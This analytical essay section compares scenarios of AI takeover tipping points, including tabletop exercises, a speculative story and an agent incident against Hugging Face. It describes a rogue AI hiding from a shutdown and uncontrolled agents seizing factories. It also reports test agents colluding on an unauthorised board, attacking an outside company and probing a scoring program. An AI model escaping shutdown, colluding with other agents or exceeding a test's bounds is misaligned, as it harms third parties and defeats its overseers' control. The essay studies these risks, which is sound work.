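Players in a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, held in Washington, D.C., went further than the committee in the slowdown ending and still thought they had lost. The group included prominent AI thinkers and people with senior government experience. According to one player's account about a year later, an AI system went rogue so conspicuously that they could hardly have hoped for a clearer warning, and they shut AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers.

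They took a few months to finish. By then a very intelligent system was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to expand.

When the game stopped, people still held nearly all the power, including the armies and the power stations, and the AI system had only a place to hide. But the players believed the world could no longer recover or, in the language of viability theory, that it had left the set of recoverable states. If they were right, the game had passed a point of no return although power had not yet shifted, and a measure of the current balance would not have detected the problem.

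They may have been wrong. Nobody played out the AI system's return. The players, who were tired and had just lost the game, only predicted that it would succeed. Agent-4 is formidable partly because hundreds of thousands of copies run in huge data centres, and a system confined to a few computers might think slowly or work only in a reduced form. But a hidden system could wait. People would eventually want to switch their data centres back on, which would give it room to grow. The outcome might depend on how long people could manage without the data centres, or how well they could search them before restarting them.

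The player who described the game offered another explanation, which was that unplugging everything had also disabled any AI systems that could have competed with the rogue one. OpenBrain avoids this mistake in the slowdown ending, where it restarts older models after shutting down Agent-4. But a defence that could keep up with a superintelligence might have to act faster than people can give orders, and the same player asked whether winning would mean racing to hand power to other AI systems. A government could defeat the rogue system and then be unable to take back control from its own defensive AI, which would also be a tipping point.

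The most useful counterfactual would be a faster shutdown. The organisers could give several groups the same crisis, let half of them unplug the servers within days, and ask outsiders to judge who had lost. If both halves lost equally often, the months of delay didn't matter. The case rests on one player's recollection. It suggests the time needed for a shutdown as a possible threshold variable but gives no value for it. The exercise only assumes the loop by which the hidden system would grow, and whether the system's power would last is unknown. The exercise clearly fails the criterion that AI holds the power.

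### RAND's Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 22 October 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, told the players in Washington that AI was their opponent, but withheld this at first to see what officials would do without that information.

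Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players across all runs, 7 were current or former senior government principals, 10 were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first half, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents haven't communicated, and their motives are unknown.

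Before they knew this, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks |

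The players considered these responses incompatible. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might control, but they doubted that the government could do it, and they didn't know which machines were most at risk.

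Once they learned that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group now thought cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public and couldn't agree whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. In every run, some players also wanted new AI systems for cyberdefence, the remedy the Washington players had discarded. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue agent had spread as far as the scenario described.

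The exercise suggests that officials might not recognise a shift of power to AI while it was happening, and that their mistake could help to complete it. Someone who blamed China in the first week would have recommended mobilising against the country whose help the United States would need in the second week. The speed of attribution could also help determine whether people were able to recover. If the agents doubled the number of machines they controlled every two days, they would control about eleven times as many after a week spent identifying them.

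Even after identifying the attacker, officials would still be unsure how much power they had lost. The players in the second half knew whom they were fighting but not how many power stations and factories people could take back. RAND could measure this, for example as the share of affected systems that operators could shut down or run by hand within a day.

Real investigators would also have a harder job than the players, because the organisers told the players that nobody controlled the agents. Agents with a secret owner could look the same from outside. The players saw this problem and asked for better ways to trace an agent's owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

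The game ended with the players' recommendations to the president, so Smith and colleagues don't report whether these would have worked. It's therefore unclear whether the agents would keep spreading once people responded, and whether they would keep control of the factories. The scenario partly meets the criterion that AI holds the power, since agents without a human master control some factories, but people still run the government and much else. In future runs, Smith and colleagues may give players a way to identify the attacker quickly, or better-protected infrastructure. Those runs could serve as a counterfactual test if the organisers also worked out the consequences of each group's choices.

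### The "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh imagines an attack on a society that AI has already weakened, whereas RAND's players faced an attack on a society much like today's. In her story, set in 2040, refrigerators and mirrors exchange data with AI assistants, and criminals use them to steal identities and attack infrastructure. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has failed to make up for the lost jobs because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth.

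An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on what to do. AI systems make more mistakes in the turmoil, which disrupts hospitals and communications further. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

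Kasirzadeh calls the attack on the grids "the tipping point", but "trigger" is a better description. On her accumulative hypothesis, the threshold lies in how resilient society still is. The story would show this if the same attack in 2030 caused a bad month and then a full recovery. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether the years of accumulated harm mattered, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents might be catastrophic for a healthy society too. A smaller attack would make the point better, because if one blackout in one country were enough to start the collapse in 2040, the earlier damage would clearly be the main cause.

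The story has at least one reinforcing loop after the attack, in which disruption causes AI errors that cause more disruption. Much of the rest is a chain in which blackouts lead to a crash and the crash leads to riots, similar to what the Flint researchers found when they looked for loops in Flint. Kasirzadeh explains why international help fails, but says little about what usually ends a blackout, such as engineers repairing the grid.

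She also leaves persistence open, since at the end of the story irreversible collapse is a real possibility but has not happened. She answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity losing its future by pointing out that today's world is far more connected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that recovery is impossible, because economies and supply chains largely recovered.

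The scenario most clearly fails the criterion about who holds the power. No AI system rules at the end, and many have stopped working properly. People have lost a great deal of *power to* get what they want, and armed groups and desperate governments have gained some *power over* others. Before the attack, the main winners were the owners of a few technology companies. The story could describe a real catastrophe, and possibly a tipping point for civilisation, without describing a tipping point in the balance of power between people and AI.

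### The attack on Hugging Face

In the real incident, agents attacked a company's systems from 11 to 13 July 2026 without their developer's knowledge. The attack began during a test of OpenAI models' hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

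Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them. RAND's players had also waited a week for an answer, but unlike OpenAI, they got it from the organisers and didn't have to find it themselves.

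This was a serious loss of control. Hundreds of agents cooperated in something their developer hadn't asked for, they harmed a company outside the test, and the people in charge found out too late to stop the attack. In Chin and colleagues' terms, keeping its agents inside the test was a goal OpenAI should have been able to achieve reliably, and it failed.

But losing control of some agents for a time is different from losing the ability to regain it. To tip the balance of power, the attack would have had to make further losses of control easier, for example by giving the agents computers that OpenAI couldn't reach, or influence over the staff who could shut them down. Instead, it led mostly to stabilising feedback, through outside investigations and OpenAI's training pauses. The second pause, in September, shows that the first corrections were incomplete, but that the company could still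 stop its models.

If OpenAI had identified its agents on 12 July 2026, eight days earlier than it did, it might have spared Hugging Face some of the damage. People would have been in charge of the agents by the end of the month either way. This counterfactual is rough, but it suggests that the delay may have increased the harm without changing who ended up in control, so it probably didn't carry anyone past a tipping point.

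The agents' apparent interest in a scoring program gave them no obvious reason to hold on to power after the test. However, even agents with a modest aim could become impossible to stop if they needed to stay running to achieve it. The important difference from *AI 2027* is that OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for cybersecurity even while suspecting it, whereas OpenAI did not depend in this way on the models it was investigating. If OpenAI came to rely on them for its security, a similar attack could be much harder to reverse.

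Later investigators can also use the time it took to trace the attack as a baseline. OpenAI took nine days to trace it to its own agents. If similar incidents took ninety days to trace a few years from now, that would be a worrying trend, even if each one did less damage.

### Comparing the cases

In the table, "open" means that the authors or players left the matter undecided. The column for *AI 2027* refers to the race ending.

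| Criterion | *AI 2027* | Washington exercise | Robot Insurgency | "Perfect storm" | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and measure | Partly | Open | Partly | No | Yes |
| Two lasting states | Partly | Open | Open | Open | No |
| Threshold variable | Open | Partly | Open | Partly | No |
| Dominant loop | Yes | Open | Open | Partly | No |
| Counterfactual | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Only by argument |
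| Persistence | Yes | Open | Open | Open | No |
| AI holds the power | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |

No case meets all seven criteria. The race ending comes closest, and estimating each month's chance of a successful shutdown and adding a later vote that fails would probably fix most of its gaps. These changes would make the scenario better for studying tipping points, but they wouldn't make its events more likely.

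The dominant loop separates the cases best. The question of whether AI holds the power has the same answer for the Washington exercise and for Hugging Face, even though the players in Washington thought their position was hopeless and OpenAI went on to contain its agents. The two cases differ in their dominant loop, because the players in Washington expected the hidden system to turn each small gain into a larger one, while OpenAI's response to the attack worked against further gains. To identify the dominant loop, the organisers of both exercises would next have to play out whether the AI systems could keep growing while people were trying to stop them.

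The loop alone can't show that power is passing to AI. A committee that used obedient AI to entrench itself, as the one in the slowdown ending might, could gain power through a loop just as strong as Agent-5's while AI gained none.
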